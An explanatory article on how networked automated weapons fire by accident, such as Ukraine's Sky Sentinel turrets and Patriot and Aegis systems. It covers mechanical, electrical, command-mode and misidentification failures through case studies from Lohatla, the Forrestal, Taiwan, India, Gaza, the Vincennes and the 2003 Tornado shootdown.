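# Accidental firing of networked automated weapons: how it happens, how it spreads and how it is prevented

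## How automated weapons decide to fire, and what linking them changes

An automated weapon is a gun or missile launcher that finds, tracks and aims at targets by machine. In some settings it also fires without a person pulling a trigger. Armed forces have fielded such weapons since about 1980, mainly against missiles and aircraft that arrive too fast for a human gunner. They increasingly connect these weapons, so that one radar, software package or operator serves many guns. Accidental firing is any discharge or launch that the responsible commander did not intend. An accidental rifle discharge usually ends after a shot or two, but an automated gun can keep firing for as long as the fault lasts, and a fault in something that several guns share can affect all of them.

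Much of the record of accidents comes from older systems. Phalanx, an American 20 mm ship's gun in production since 1978, can detect, evaluate, track and engage targets by itself. More than 20 countries operate it on hundreds of ships, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*. Patriot is an American ground-based missile system that links a large radar and a crewed control station to several launchers. Its crew can approve each launch or let the computer launch unless someone intervenes. Aegis, the combat system of American and some allied warships, connects a ship's radar, computers and missile launchers. Its settings also range from manual control to automatic firing.

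Ukraine has since used the same idea on land with a much cheaper gun. Sky Sentinel, a turret built around a heavy machine gun, mainly targets Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities by the hundred. It is simple enough to illustrate the whole firing cycle.

### The firing cycle of one turret

A turret of this type has a radar feed, a camera, a computer, motors that turn and raise the gun, and an electric trigger. An engagement has seven steps.

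| Step | Part that performs it | Who or what can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar, on the turret or elsewhere | Filters that discard birds and ground echoes; loss of the radar feed |
| Tracking | Software, using radar data and then the camera | Loss of the target from view; an operator who drops the track |
| Classification | Image-recognition software, sometimes with a radio identity check | An operator who changes the label; a reply from a friendly aircraft |
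| Permission | An operator, or a rule in the software | The operator; a commander's order to hold fire |
| Aiming | Ballistic software and motors | Stops that keep the barrel out of certain directions; a cut in motor power |
| Firing | Electric trigger | A safety switch or interlock |
| Ceasing | Software that ends the burst, or the operator | Release of the trigger; an empty ammunition belt |

An interlock is a device that physically prevents firing until a separate condition is met. As the firing cycle advances, fewer people and programs can correct an error. Several can correct a bad track, but once the gun is firing, only its own hardware and whoever controls it can stop it.

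Radar gives the turret an object's rough position, but at low altitude it also detects birds, so the software must first tell a bird from a Shahed drone. It uses the radar echoes to build a track, the system's running record of one detected object's position, speed and assigned identity. The camera then acquires the object, and the software measures its speed and path more precisely, corrects for wind and calculates where to point the gun. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian air force reserve officer, gave a similar account in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026), saying that radar maintains the track while machine vision computes the intercept point, and the gun fires a burst into the drone's path.

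To hit a crossing drone, the gun must aim a distance *v × t* ahead of it, where *v* is the drone's speed and *t* is the time the bullet takes to reach it. Conventional Shaheds cruise at roughly 185 km/h. Meduza's *Kyiv starts installing turrets to defend against jet-powered drones* (2026) reports that the newer jet-powered models fly three to four times faster, so 600 km/h, or 167 metres per second, is a fair working figure. A 12.7 mm bullet takes about a second and a half to cover a kilometre. At that range the gun must aim some 250 metres ahead of the drone, and a ten percent error in the measured speed moves the burst 25 metres. Mechanical slack adds to this error. Sky Sentinel's developers told UNITED24 Media that a millimetre of play in a moving part could become tens of metres of error at range.

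To classify an object, the software scores how closely it resembles the drones in its training images and treats it as a target if the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer drones but mistakes more birds and friendly aircraft for targets. Larger systems also use identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly transponder can fail and many small drones carry none.

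Permission to fire depends on standing orders as well as on the person at the console. NATO air defence units work under one of three orders: "weapons hold" allows them to fire only in self-defence or on a direct order, "weapons tight" only at targets positively identified as hostile, and "weapons free" at anything not positively identified as friendly. Commanders can also divide the airspace between fighters and ground-based defences. In InternetUA's *Боротьба з реактивними БПЛА* (2026), the air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said that fighters now intercept many jet drones, and that ground-based defences cannot work in those zones because of the risk to Ukrainian aircraft.

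Once the gun fires by mistake, a person or a machine has to stop it, and the time to stop runs from the first unintended shot to the last. The M2 Browning, one of the guns that Sky Sentinel carries, fires about 450 to 600 rounds a minute. If an operator needs two seconds to notice a wrong burst and release the trigger, the gun will have fired 15 to 20 bullets. Each can travel more than six kilometres, although the gun is effective against drones only to about one kilometre.

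### Unintended discharge and unintended engagement

Accidental firing covers two different failures, and they enter the cycle at different points.

In an unintended discharge, a weapon fires because of a mechanical, electrical or command fault, with no target selected. A trigger circuit may close when it should be open, or a jammed part may release. The standard example is the 2007 accident at Lohatla, South Africa, where an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise. Better target recognition does not prevent this failure, because recognition plays no part in it.

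In an unintended engagement, the weapon works as built but fires at something it should not, because the target was wrongly identified. One example is the Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft over Iraq in 2003. An engagement that hits one's own or allied forces is friendly fire, also called fratricide in military reports. A safety catch does little to prevent unintended engagements, because the crew has released it on purpose.

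Some accidents begin as an intended engagement and end as an unintended discharge, as when a gun fires at a proper target and then fails to stop. Falling wreckage is a separate hazard. Khrapchynskyi warned that the warhead of an intercepted drone can explode at window height as it falls, and this can kill people even when the turret has done exactly what its commander wanted.

### Who gives permission

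Designers can arrange the permission step in three ways. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each engagement. With a human "on the loop", the weapon fires by itself once its criteria are met, unless a supervising person stops it. This setting is called automatic mode. With a human "out of the loop", no person takes part after the weapon is switched on.

If the operator does nothing because they are distracted, confused or cut off from the gun, it cannot fire under an approval arrangement but can still fire under a veto. A veto also works only if the operator has enough time to use it. If the weapon fires before a person can react, nobody is really in control of that shot, whatever the designers call the arrangement.

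The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret* describes a compact front-line weapon for use against drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so resist jamming. The ministry says the turret detects and tracks a drone and calculates its flight path, and the operator confirms the engagement by pressing one button. The operator therefore approves a target that the software has already chosen and a firing solution that it has already computed. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops AI-Controlled Turrets to Shoot Down Drones Using Fiber Optics* (2026) dates footage of one such shootdown to 9 May 2026. The ministry did not identify the turret as Sky Sentinel.

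Accounts of Sky Sentinel are less specific about the operator's role. UNITED24 Media wrote that the operator "simply monitors the system" while the turret handles aiming and ballistics. Ihnat told the news agency AFP that the Kyiv turrets use artificial intelligence "to eliminate the human factor", according to *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* (Ayobami, 2026). *Sky Sentinel*, by a US Army colonel (Serowik, 2026), describes a turret that detects, tracks and engages autonomously. These accounts fit an operator who can veto a shot better than one who must approve it. They don't prove this, because an operator who monitors may still hold the trigger, and Ihnat may have meant only that nobody aims by hand. The button press is documented for the compact turret, but it remains unclear whether the guns over Kyiv require one.

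Neither the ministry, in describing its push-button turret, nor the government's fundraising platform, in announcing the Kyiv guns, said how many turrets one operator watches. The number matters because an operator has only seconds to approve each engagement. A conventional Shahed flying straight at a turret takes about 20 seconds to cross the last kilometre, and a jet-powered one takes five to six and a half seconds. The defence ministry is also preparing for Russian drones that reach about 800 km/h, according to ТСН's *Турелі проти реактивних «Шахедів» і дрони на 800 км/год* (2026), and these would cross it in four and a half seconds. If each decision takes two seconds, one person can approve two engagements in those four and a half seconds, so a third turret with its own target must wait or fire without approval.

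Older sentry guns gave their operators far more time than weapons aimed at jet drones do, because their targets were people on foot. Since about 2008 the Israeli army has kept machine guns in armoured pillboxes along the Gaza border. Soldiers in a control room aim and fire them using feeds from cameras and other sensors. In 2010 South Korea tried out the SGR-A1, a Samsung Techwin sentry gun, in the demilitarized zone. It could detect and follow a person by camera. Some early descriptions included an automatic firing mode, but the company maintained that a soldier had to authorise any shot. Both borders had the components for automatic fire well before Ukraine did.

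### What linked weapons share

At the most basic level, linked weapons share tracks. A distant radar detects a drone and passes its track to the guns over a data link, the radio network that weapons and sensors use to share tracks, identities and orders. A drone flying at 600 km/h takes two minutes to arrive if the radar detects it 20 kilometres away. That leaves time to warn the crew and turn the gun, whereas a turret that could detect drones only within its own range would have seconds. Sky Sentinel depends on radar in this way, though descriptions differ on where the radar is. UNITED24 Media describes the turret as receiving radar data, while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys newest automated remote-controlled turrets in Kyiv Oblast* (2026) describes a tracking radar integrated with the gun.

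When one crew or one IFF check labels an object friendly, hostile or unknown, every weapon on the network receives that label with the track. The other crews do not have to identify the object again, so they may never check whether the label is right.

A tighter link lets one unit fire on another's data. American Aegis ships with Cooperative Engagement Capability can launch at a target that only another ship's radar has detected. The US Army is building a similar network for its ground-based missiles, including Patriot. Ukraine may follow, since its defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, has discussed with air defence crews combining different missile systems into a single tactical network, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026).

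How far a false track can spread depends on how directly each weapon acts on data from other sensors. Sky Sentinel's camera has to acquire the drone before the software can aim, so a radar track of something that isn't there should leave the gun without a target, provided that the software requires the camera's confirmation. A launcher that fires on remote data alone doesn't have this second check.

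Weapons also share things other than the data link. Turrets of one model run the same software, and an update can change the behaviour of all of them on the same day. Guns at one site may draw on one power supply, and one tired operator may supervise several turrets from the same control room. A common-cause failure is one in which several weapons or safeguards fail because of a fault in something they share, such as a part, a software version or a data feed. In a cascade, one weapon's fault or firing causes others to fire. Two turrets that both misread a bird because they run the same faulty software have a common-cause failure, but if the second fires because the first reported the bird as hostile, that is a cascade.

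Militaries accept these dependencies because the benefits are large. The most obvious benefit is speed. Khmara has said that the jet drones force Ukraine's air defences to detect targets and react as fast as possible.

Each turret also covers only a small area. Ihnat put its reach at about a kilometre, a little more in good conditions, which gives it a circle of roughly three square kilometres. Sky Sentinel's developers estimate that a city needs 10 to 30 turrets. Thirty turrets with no overlap would cover about 94 square kilometres, while Kyiv occupies more than 800. The estimate makes sense only if the turrets stand at chosen places and receive warning of incoming targets from another source. Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises President Volodymyr Zelensky on defence technology, has likewise described the turret as protection for a single site, such as a bridge or a power substation, and as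 the last layer of defence after the others have failed.

Automated turrets also need fewer people. A machine gun on a truck needs a crew every night to drive, search the sky and shoot, while a turret that searches and aims automatically needs someone to watch a screen. Each additional turret that the same person can watch saves more staff, so an army short of soldiers has a reason to assign more turrets to each person.

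### How many turrets are in service

Ukraine's state-backed defence technology cluster, Brave1, began work on automated turrets in 2024, and Sky Sentinel was still in early combat testing in May 2025. Air defence units in the Sumy region, near the Russian border, received a batch in August 2026, according to Lrytas' *Žaidimas keičiasi* (2026). On 5 October UNITED24 (2026), the government's fundraising platform, announced that more than 12 were protecting Kyiv and that eight more would soon go to the surrounding region. The air force has been mounting turrets on the capital's bridges, among civilians, and Beskrestnov has advised residents to stay behind interior walls when the guns fire.

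A week later Khmara said that hundreds of heavy turrets were in service against jet-powered drones, according to *Україна масштабує боротьбу з реактивними дронами* and ТСН. The minister was counting large-calibre turrets and did not separate those that aim by software from those that a person steers by remote control. The only published counts of Sky Sentinels are the dozen or so in Kyiv and the eight for its region.

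So far the turrets account for a small part of Ukraine's air defence. In late October the defence ministry announced that automated turrets had brought down dozens of drones over Kyiv in a month. It also credited them with more than 60 targets in a project that lets private companies run air defence teams, according to *Приватна ППО знищила вже понад 60 цілей за допомогою автоматизованих турелей* (Укрінформ, 2026). The second figure is doubtful because the ministry had given the same number two weeks earlier for all the private teams together, as Vivdych (2026) pointed out in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv*. By the ministry's count, Ukraine intercepted 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds in October. Even if "dozens" means 90 and all of them were jets, the Kyiv turrets shot down about 3 percent of that total. Ihnat said that the turrets were not the reason Ukraine was downing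 more jet drones, and that their share was low because there were still too few turrets.

Khmara's ministry plans to field more turrets, as well as turrets with a longer range. Russia launched more than 63,000 attack drones in the first nine months of 2026. A jet-powered drone costs $100,000 to $200,000, while a Sky Sentinel turret costs about $150,000 and can fire again the next night. Britain is sending Ukraine more than 20 remotely guided turrets bought from Estonia, and Serowik has recommended that the US Army adopt similar cheap automated guns.

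## Mechanical, electrical and command faults that fire a weapon

Each turret that Ukraine adds is another weapon that can fire by accident, which can happen in three ways. A part can break, making the gun move or fire even though its crew has set it not to. Stray current, for example from a faulty cable, can reach the firing circuit and set off an electric igniter, which burns when enough current passes through it, whatever the source. Or an operator can give a valid launch command in the wrong mode, for example by going through a practice launch on a system that is ready for combat, and the weapon then launches as designed.

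The best-documented cases involve a towed anti-aircraft gun, an unguided rocket, two guided missiles and an explosive drone. Software did not choose the target in any of them. They are relevant to automated turrets, which also have powered mounts, electric triggers and settings that a person can get wrong.

### A broken part: Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during a live-fire exercise at the army's Combat Training Centre at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, described the accident to parliament in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). Eight Oerlikon 35 mm guns, each with two barrels and a crew of four, stood 20 metres apart in a line, facing ground targets up to two kilometres away. After they opened fire, the gun at the right-hand end jammed. Technicians repaired it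 while the other seven kept firing, which Lekota called a normal drill. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung completely to the left, and one barrel fired a burst along the line. The seven crews to the left had 28 members, so if the casualties were all gunners, the burst hit most of the people in its path.

The gun had two modes. In electric mode, the barrel was free to move and a computer kept it within preset boundaries. In manual mode, the crew pointed the gun at the target and clamped the barrel. Lekota said all eight guns were in manual mode that day, so no computer should have been steering the gun and the clamp should have held it still.

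A military board of inquiry under a retired general, Johan Jooste, traced the swing to a mechanical failure. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported the board's main finding that, on gun number 124, the link had broken between a selector lever and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side. The lever's full name, "hand-motor actuator selector", suggests that it switches the gearbox between a hand crank and a motor. If so, a broken link could have left the motor engaged after the crew had selected the hand crank, but the findings that Lekota announced do not include that detail.

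They don't explain the shots either. The crew had just resumed firing, so the gunner may have been holding the trigger down when the gun began to turn. The broken link would then have redirected a burst the gunner meant to fire at the range. If nobody was holding the trigger, something else must also have failed.

Accounts of the burst differ widely. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), published the day after the accident, described a gun that swung about like a high-pressure hose until its magazines were empty. The Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) and Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) both relied on Lekota's speech to parliament, but their figures do not match the government's text of it. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) reported a very short burst but also claimed that the gun stopped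 because it had run out of ammunition.

| Account | Rounds fired | Duration | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosken and colleagues | Hundreds, from two 250-round magazines | Until the magazines were empty | 360 degrees |
| Lekota, government text | 15 to 20, from one barrel | Under a second | Completely to the left |
| Mail & Guardian | 15 to 20, from one barrel | One-eighth of a second | Completely to the left |
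| The Register | No figure | One-eighth of a second | No figure |
| Engelbrecht | Eight | Two seconds | 90 degrees |

The gun's rate of fire rules out some of these combinations. Each barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, or nine a second, so it needs roughly one and a half to two seconds to fire 15 to 20 rounds and a little under a second to fire eight. In an eighth of a second it can fire one or two. Most likely, the gun fired either 15 to 20 rounds in about two seconds or eight rounds in just under one. The figures for rounds and duration seem to have been mixed up. Hundreds of rounds from two barrels would have taken many seconds, and Lekota gave the capacity of each magazine as 137 rounds, not 250.

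On either of the more likely readings, the gun fired for two seconds or less, which is no longer than an operator needs to react. The burst would have ended before anyone could reach the controls, although Hosken and colleagues wrote that an officer tried to shut the gun down and could not because a "computer gremlin" had taken over.

Engelbrecht reported that the military board and a separate police investigation both attributed the accident to a mechanical error and cleared the software and the soldiers. Some retellings suggested a computer fault. The Register asked whether a software glitch was to blame, and a defence blog ran the story under the heading *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* (MountainRunner). Jim O'Halloran, an air defence specialist at the publisher Jane's, said within days that this was "not a robot gone out of control", according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to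 blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says*. He suspected that a jammed shell had set off other ammunition. The board found a different cause but agreed that the software was not at fault. The software explanation was plausible because a computer could control this type of gun, but by the minister's account it was not doing so that day.

Richard Young, the head of a South African defence electronics company, disputed the finding that nobody had been negligent. He told Engelbrecht that, on the information he had, the gun's end-stops, physical blocks that limit how far it can turn, were not in place. He said they would have halted the swing and disconnected the mount's electrical and hydraulic systems. Young knew the weapon from his company's work on two upgrade programmes for air defence artillery in the 1990s. He told ITWeb soon after the accident that he had seen a gun go out of control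 several times during firing trials. The testers had strung a rope between two steel poles to keep it from swinging, but the gun eventually knocked the poles down.

Young did not claim to have been at Lohatla, and the findings made public do not mention end-stops. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, later raised the same point in Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*. He argued that the gun has fixed pins that limit its arc of fire, so a broken part in the drive should not have been enough to cause the accident. The full report could settle the question, but Lekota's spokesman said in January 2008 that the ministry was unlikely to release all of it, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). Groenewald was still asking for it under a later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu.

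The inquiry also found that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, which Army Technology described as broken spring pins and a design flaw. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and Lekota said that the manufacturer had neither reported this to South Africa nor explained how to correct it. Routine use had not exposed the problem. Two days before the accident, another battery had fired between 500 and 800 rounds from each of eight guns without trouble. The army withdrew the guns, and the board recommended a redesign and new acceptance tests. Because all the guns shared one design, each additional gun on the firing line raised the chance that at least one would fail.

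### Stray current: the USS Forrestal, 1967

On 29 July 1967 the American aircraft carrier Forrestal was preparing to launch an air strike on North Vietnam. An F-4B fighter carrying unguided Zuni rockets stood near the stern. According to the US Navy history office's account, *H-008-6* (Cox, 2017), one rocket ignited as the pilot switched from external power to the aircraft's own generators. It flew across the deck and ruptured the fuel tank of an A-4 attack jet.

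The National Interest's *How a Tragic Fire Nearly Destroyed a U.S. Navy Aircraft Carrier* describes two safety steps that should have kept current away from the rockets while the aircraft was among others on deck. Crews were supposed to wait until just before take-off to plug in the cable to the rocket launcher. Most of them took this to mean on the catapult, where a stray rocket would fly out to sea. They were also supposed to leave in place a safety pin, which blocked current to the rockets, until seconds before launch. But large strikes had to leave quickly, so crews had begun to save time by plugging in the cable while aircraft were still parked and pulling the pins early.

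Either shortcut was fairly safe as long as the other step stayed in place. *Was it the Radar?*, a technical reconstruction of the accident in *In Compliance Magazine*, shows how both safeguards failed on one aircraft. The pilot, Jim Bangert, was his squadron's armament safety officer and disliked connecting the cable early. His crew assured him that the new procedure was approved, and he relied on the pin as his last protection. At 10:45 a weapons loader plugged in the cable and also pulled the pin, which Bangert, sitting in the cockpit, did not know. Six minutes later he switched over the power, and the rocket fired even though his master arming switch was off.

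The pin might not have stopped the rocket from firing even if the loader had left it in. James Russell, a retired admiral who reviewed the investigation, found that the switch underneath it was badly designed and regularly short-circuited in bench tests, often whether the pin was in or out. Salt air corroded the pins, and a slightly loose pin could leave the launcher armed. The aircraft had six interlocks to keep a firing command from reaching the launcher, but a surge could bypass them by jumping from the power line to the firing wire inside the launcher's own connection. Investigators reproduced such surges on other F-4Bs. Leaving the cable unplugged would have been safer, because a surge would then have had no path to the rocket.

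Many engineering texts instead say that the ship's radar induced the current. The magazine's reconstruction rejects this theory because the rocket fired at the moment Bangert threw the power switches, and neither of the two suspected radars had its main beam near his aircraft.

Most of the damage came from bombs that exploded in the fire. The rocket's impact knocked one or probably two 1,000-pound bombs off the A-4 and into burning fuel. They were an old type that Forrestal had taken aboard the day before because newer bombs were scarce. Cox writes that the captain, John Beling, considered them extremely dangerous, but getting rid of them would have meant cancelling the day's mission. The firefighters had trained on newer bombs, which would have given them about ten minutes to put out the fire. The first old bomb exploded after 94 seconds and killed almost the entire specialist team. A second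 went off nine seconds later. The initial investigation counted seven major explosions in four minutes, and later analysis found that at least nine bombs had exploded, including eight old ones.

The blasts opened holes in the deck, and burning fuel poured through them into the sleeping quarters. The fire killed 134 people, injured 161 and destroyed 21 aircraft. According to In Compliance Magazine, only 28 of the dead were on the flight deck. The newer bombs in the fire burned or melted without detonating. Beling told the investigators that his crew could have controlled the fire in three minutes.

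In January 1969, about a year and a half after the Forrestal fire, hot exhaust from an aircraft starter ignited a Zuni rocket on the carrier Enterprise. The series of explosions that followed killed 28 people and injured 314, far fewer deaths but more injuries than on Forrestal. Cox writes that the crew contained the fire faster because of the lessons of Forrestal and because there were no old, unstable bombs.

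The investigators listed poor and outdated technical documentation, at every level of command, as a contributing cause. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA-59)* notes that their report cited errors in the safety checks on the rocket but held nobody aboard directly responsible.

### A valid command in the wrong mode: Taiwan and India

Electrical faults fired the Zuni rocket without any command. Crews launched the missiles in Taiwan in 2016 and in India in 2022, and both launches were possible only because connectors that should have been unplugged were plugged in.

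At 8:10 on the morning of 1 July 2016, a Taiwanese navy corvette in harbour at Kaohsiung accidentally launched a Hsiung Feng III supersonic anti-ship missile, hours before an exercise that was only meant to simulate the launch of one missile. The missile flew about 75 kilometres and struck a fishing boat, according to DW's *Taiwan admits accidental missile launch* (2016). It went through the boat's superstructure without exploding, as The Maritime Executive's *Taiwanese Navy Missile Misfire Hits Fishing Boat* (2016) reported, but killed the captain and injured three crew members.

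The defence ministry's investigation found a series of small errors, according to the Taipei Times (2016). The corvette carried four missiles, and only two had safety devices. A petty officer, Kao Chia-chun, was supposed to attach "fire plugs", the connectors that carry launch orders, to those two. His supervisor misunderstood the orders, which the navy admitted were ambiguous, and thought the drill required all four missiles. He asked for four plugs, the weapons officers handed over four, and Kao connected them all. The supervisor then left the operations room.

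Prosecutors found that Kao was alone for up to seven minutes. He decided to practise unsupervised although the system was in combat mode, and he did not notice that missiles three and four were ready for live fire, according to Space Daily. He went through the launch sequence and pressed the button. Nobody could destroy the missile in flight because the navy fits a self-destruct device only for formal exercises, according to a ministry statement reported by the Liberty Times. The exercise should not have been scheduled because the ship's commander had been in post for less than three months, the minimum for a drill of that level. Prosecutors charged Kao, his supervisor and the weapons officer. The navy promised to redesign the missile system to prevent accidental launches.

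On 9 March 2022, an Indian air force unit accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It landed about 125 kilometres inside the country and damaged a wall in a residential area, but hurt nobody, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). The missile was unarmed, and Pakistan did not fire back (Kimball, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, 2022).

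The government's explanation changed over the following months. On 11 March it said that a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had caused the launch (Kadidal and Gairola, *Technical fault causes Indian missile to crash in Pakistan*). The defence minister did not mention a malfunction in parliament a few days later, and serving officers told The Wire that they took the omission as a clue to the real cause. In August, after a court of inquiry, the air force attributed the launch to three officers who had deviated from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them.

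One of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan* quotes the air force's reply. According to the reply, the missiles were on a mobile launcher that was about to travel by road as part of an inspection. The convoy commander had not made sure that the crew disconnected the missiles' "combat connectors" from a junction box before the launcher moved. The inquiry found that the combat crew knew the connectors were still attached but did not stop the launcher's commander from launching.

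Sharma blamed two other officers, a squadron leader and an air commodore, who he said overrode pop-up safety warnings and ignored a conspicuous red warning about the danger of firing a live weapon. The air force called his allegations against the air commodore baseless. It also rejected his claim that he could not have prevented the launch, on the grounds that he had been inside the launcher and had watched what the operations officer did. The public extracts of the reply do not explain why anyone gave a launch command during an inspection. A practice launch on a missile that the crew had forgotten to disconnect, or had not thought they needed to, would fit the known facts. "Technical malfunction" is a poor explanation because, according to the findings, the launcher carried out the command it received.

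Kao, the Taiwanese petty officer, was alone, and a supervisor in the room might have stopped him. But India's crew included several officers and the launch still happened, so a second person is a less dependable safeguard than the Taiwanese case alone would suggest. Disconnecting the missiles would have prevented both launches. Kao's button press would have sent no order to missiles three and four if they had been unplugged, and the BrahMos could not have received a launch command with its combat connectors detached.

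Crews of turrets and air defence batteries also need practice, and they will often want to train on the equipment they use in combat. If they use the same console for both, a crew that is mistaken about its mode can launch a weapon during a drill. The consequences depend on what lies in the missile's path. One misfired Indian BrahMos missile landed in Pakistan. In *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (Press Information Department, 2022), Pakistan's government asked whether India kept its missiles primed for launch during maintenance, why the missile had not destroyed itself and why India had been slow to notify it. It warned that with such short flight times, a misinterpretation could have led to countermeasures in self-defence. India's government told the High Court in 2023 that the misfire could have led to a warlike situation, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos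 Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

### An explosive drone that detonated after its remote control was off

An explosive drone is both the launcher and the warhead, so its crew has to keep it safe both before and after launch. In late September 2026, Israeli soldiers at a post near Beit Hanoun, in northern Gaza, launched two Atalef ("Bat") drones. The first reached its target, but the second crashed inside the post (Ben Kimon, 2026, *IDF extends attack-drone freeze after explosion killed two reservists*).

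Israel National News' *They tried to move it to safety* (2026) gives the army's preliminary account of an accident with a drone carrying an explosive charge. The drone probably hit a cable or pole as it rose, and it fell onto a canopy. Its two operators, both certified and experienced, switched off the remote control, after which a safety mechanism was supposed to prevent the charge from exploding. They picked up the drone to carry it away from the other soldiers, and it exploded and killed them both.

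The army had not explained the detonation by 27 September. It was examining whether a technical malfunction had caused it, and thought interference by Hamas unlikely because it did not know of Hamas having that ability. The crash may have damaged the drone's detonator or its wiring. Switching off a remote control stops the operator's commands, but it does not separate the detonator from the explosive and may not cut the power on board.

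The Jerusalem Post's *IDF drone involved in recent fatal accident has history of failures* cites a report by the broadcaster N12 that Atalef drones had failed to detonate at least seven times before, and that in three incidents in 2025 they had exploded while soldiers were examining them. The army's combat engineering unit, Yahalom, investigated these incidents and told soldiers not to approach or move a fallen Atalef and to call bomb disposal instead. Nobody called bomb disposal at Beit Hanoun. The army suspended flights of all its attack drones and later extended the suspension to 4 October.

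## Automatic defences that fire at the wrong target

Better pins, connectors and drills could have prevented most of the accidents described so far, but they do little to prevent an unintended engagement, which results from mistaking one target for another. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and killed both men aboard as they flew back to their base in Kuwait.

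### How a system assigns an identity

Software labels a track by comparing its speed, height and path with stored descriptions of threats and considering any IFF reply. Some systems also identify the type of threat. A turret with a camera also uses the score from its image-recognition software, known as an image classifier.

| Input | What it suggests | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Many missiles fly faster than crewed aircraft | Speeds overlap: a jet-powered Shahed at 600 km/h is no faster than many crewed jets |
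| Height and path | An attacker descends towards whatever it is attacking | So does an aircraft coming in to land |
| IFF reply | A correct code marks a friendly aircraft | The transponder fails, the battery lacks the right codes, or the software attaches the reply to another track |
| Camera image | The shape shows what kind of object it is | Darkness, fog, distance or an unfamiliar model changes the picture |

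Returning aircraft are at particular risk because they fly towards the place the weapons defend. In December 2024 the crew of the American cruiser Gettysburg mistook a US Navy F/A-18F for a threat and shot it down as it prepared to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

An IFF reply can also mislead if it is assigned to the wrong track. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The Pentagon said shortly afterwards that the ship had fired partly because the airliner was sending both its civilian signal and one similar to an F-14 fighter's. Officials familiar with the Navy's investigation later told ABC News that the airliner had sent only the civilian signal and that the military one "came from a distant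 plane", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988).

*The Fog of War*, from the Naval History and Heritage Command, recounts that the captain of the Vincennes was fighting a surface action when he received a report that an F-14 had taken off and was heading for his ship. The commander of a nearby frigate, who had also been told the aircraft was an F-14, pointed his missile radar at it. A warplane's crew would probably have reacted, but this aircraft did not. It was an airliner. The Vincennes's crew fired the missiles themselves, but an automatic launch based on the same identification would have hit the same aircraft.

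### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's own transmissions, so a Patriot crew has to expect one to fly straight at them. During the invasion of Iraq, the Patriots were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but their crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry, which had access to the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from American witnesses.

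The first failure was in the Tornado's transponder. Ground crew checked its encrypted IFF, known as Mode 4, before the engines started, and it worked. A British missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF interrogation during the mission. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The board thought a power supply failure was the most likely explanation, and it found that the cockpit might not display some failures of this kind. The RAF had a procedure for flying home with a failed transponder, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

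The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. It followed the published speeds and heights. As it began its descent, its flight profile matched the Patriot computer's description of an anti-radiation missile. The description was very broad because it covered the many types available worldwide. The board thought it should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. A senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that "many coalition aircraft could meet its engagement criteria".

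The Patriot crew's screen now showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming towards them. The battery sent an IFF interrogation and got no answer. Its Mode 4 equipment was working, but it did not have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. Having them may not have helped in this case, because a transponder without power would probably not have answered in Mode 1 either.

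The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery that had proper voice and data links. The board thought a crew with a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It also thought the missing links might have contributed to the battery's difficulty in getting the Mode 1 codes. The delay in delivering the equipment may therefore have weakened two safeguards that seemed independent.

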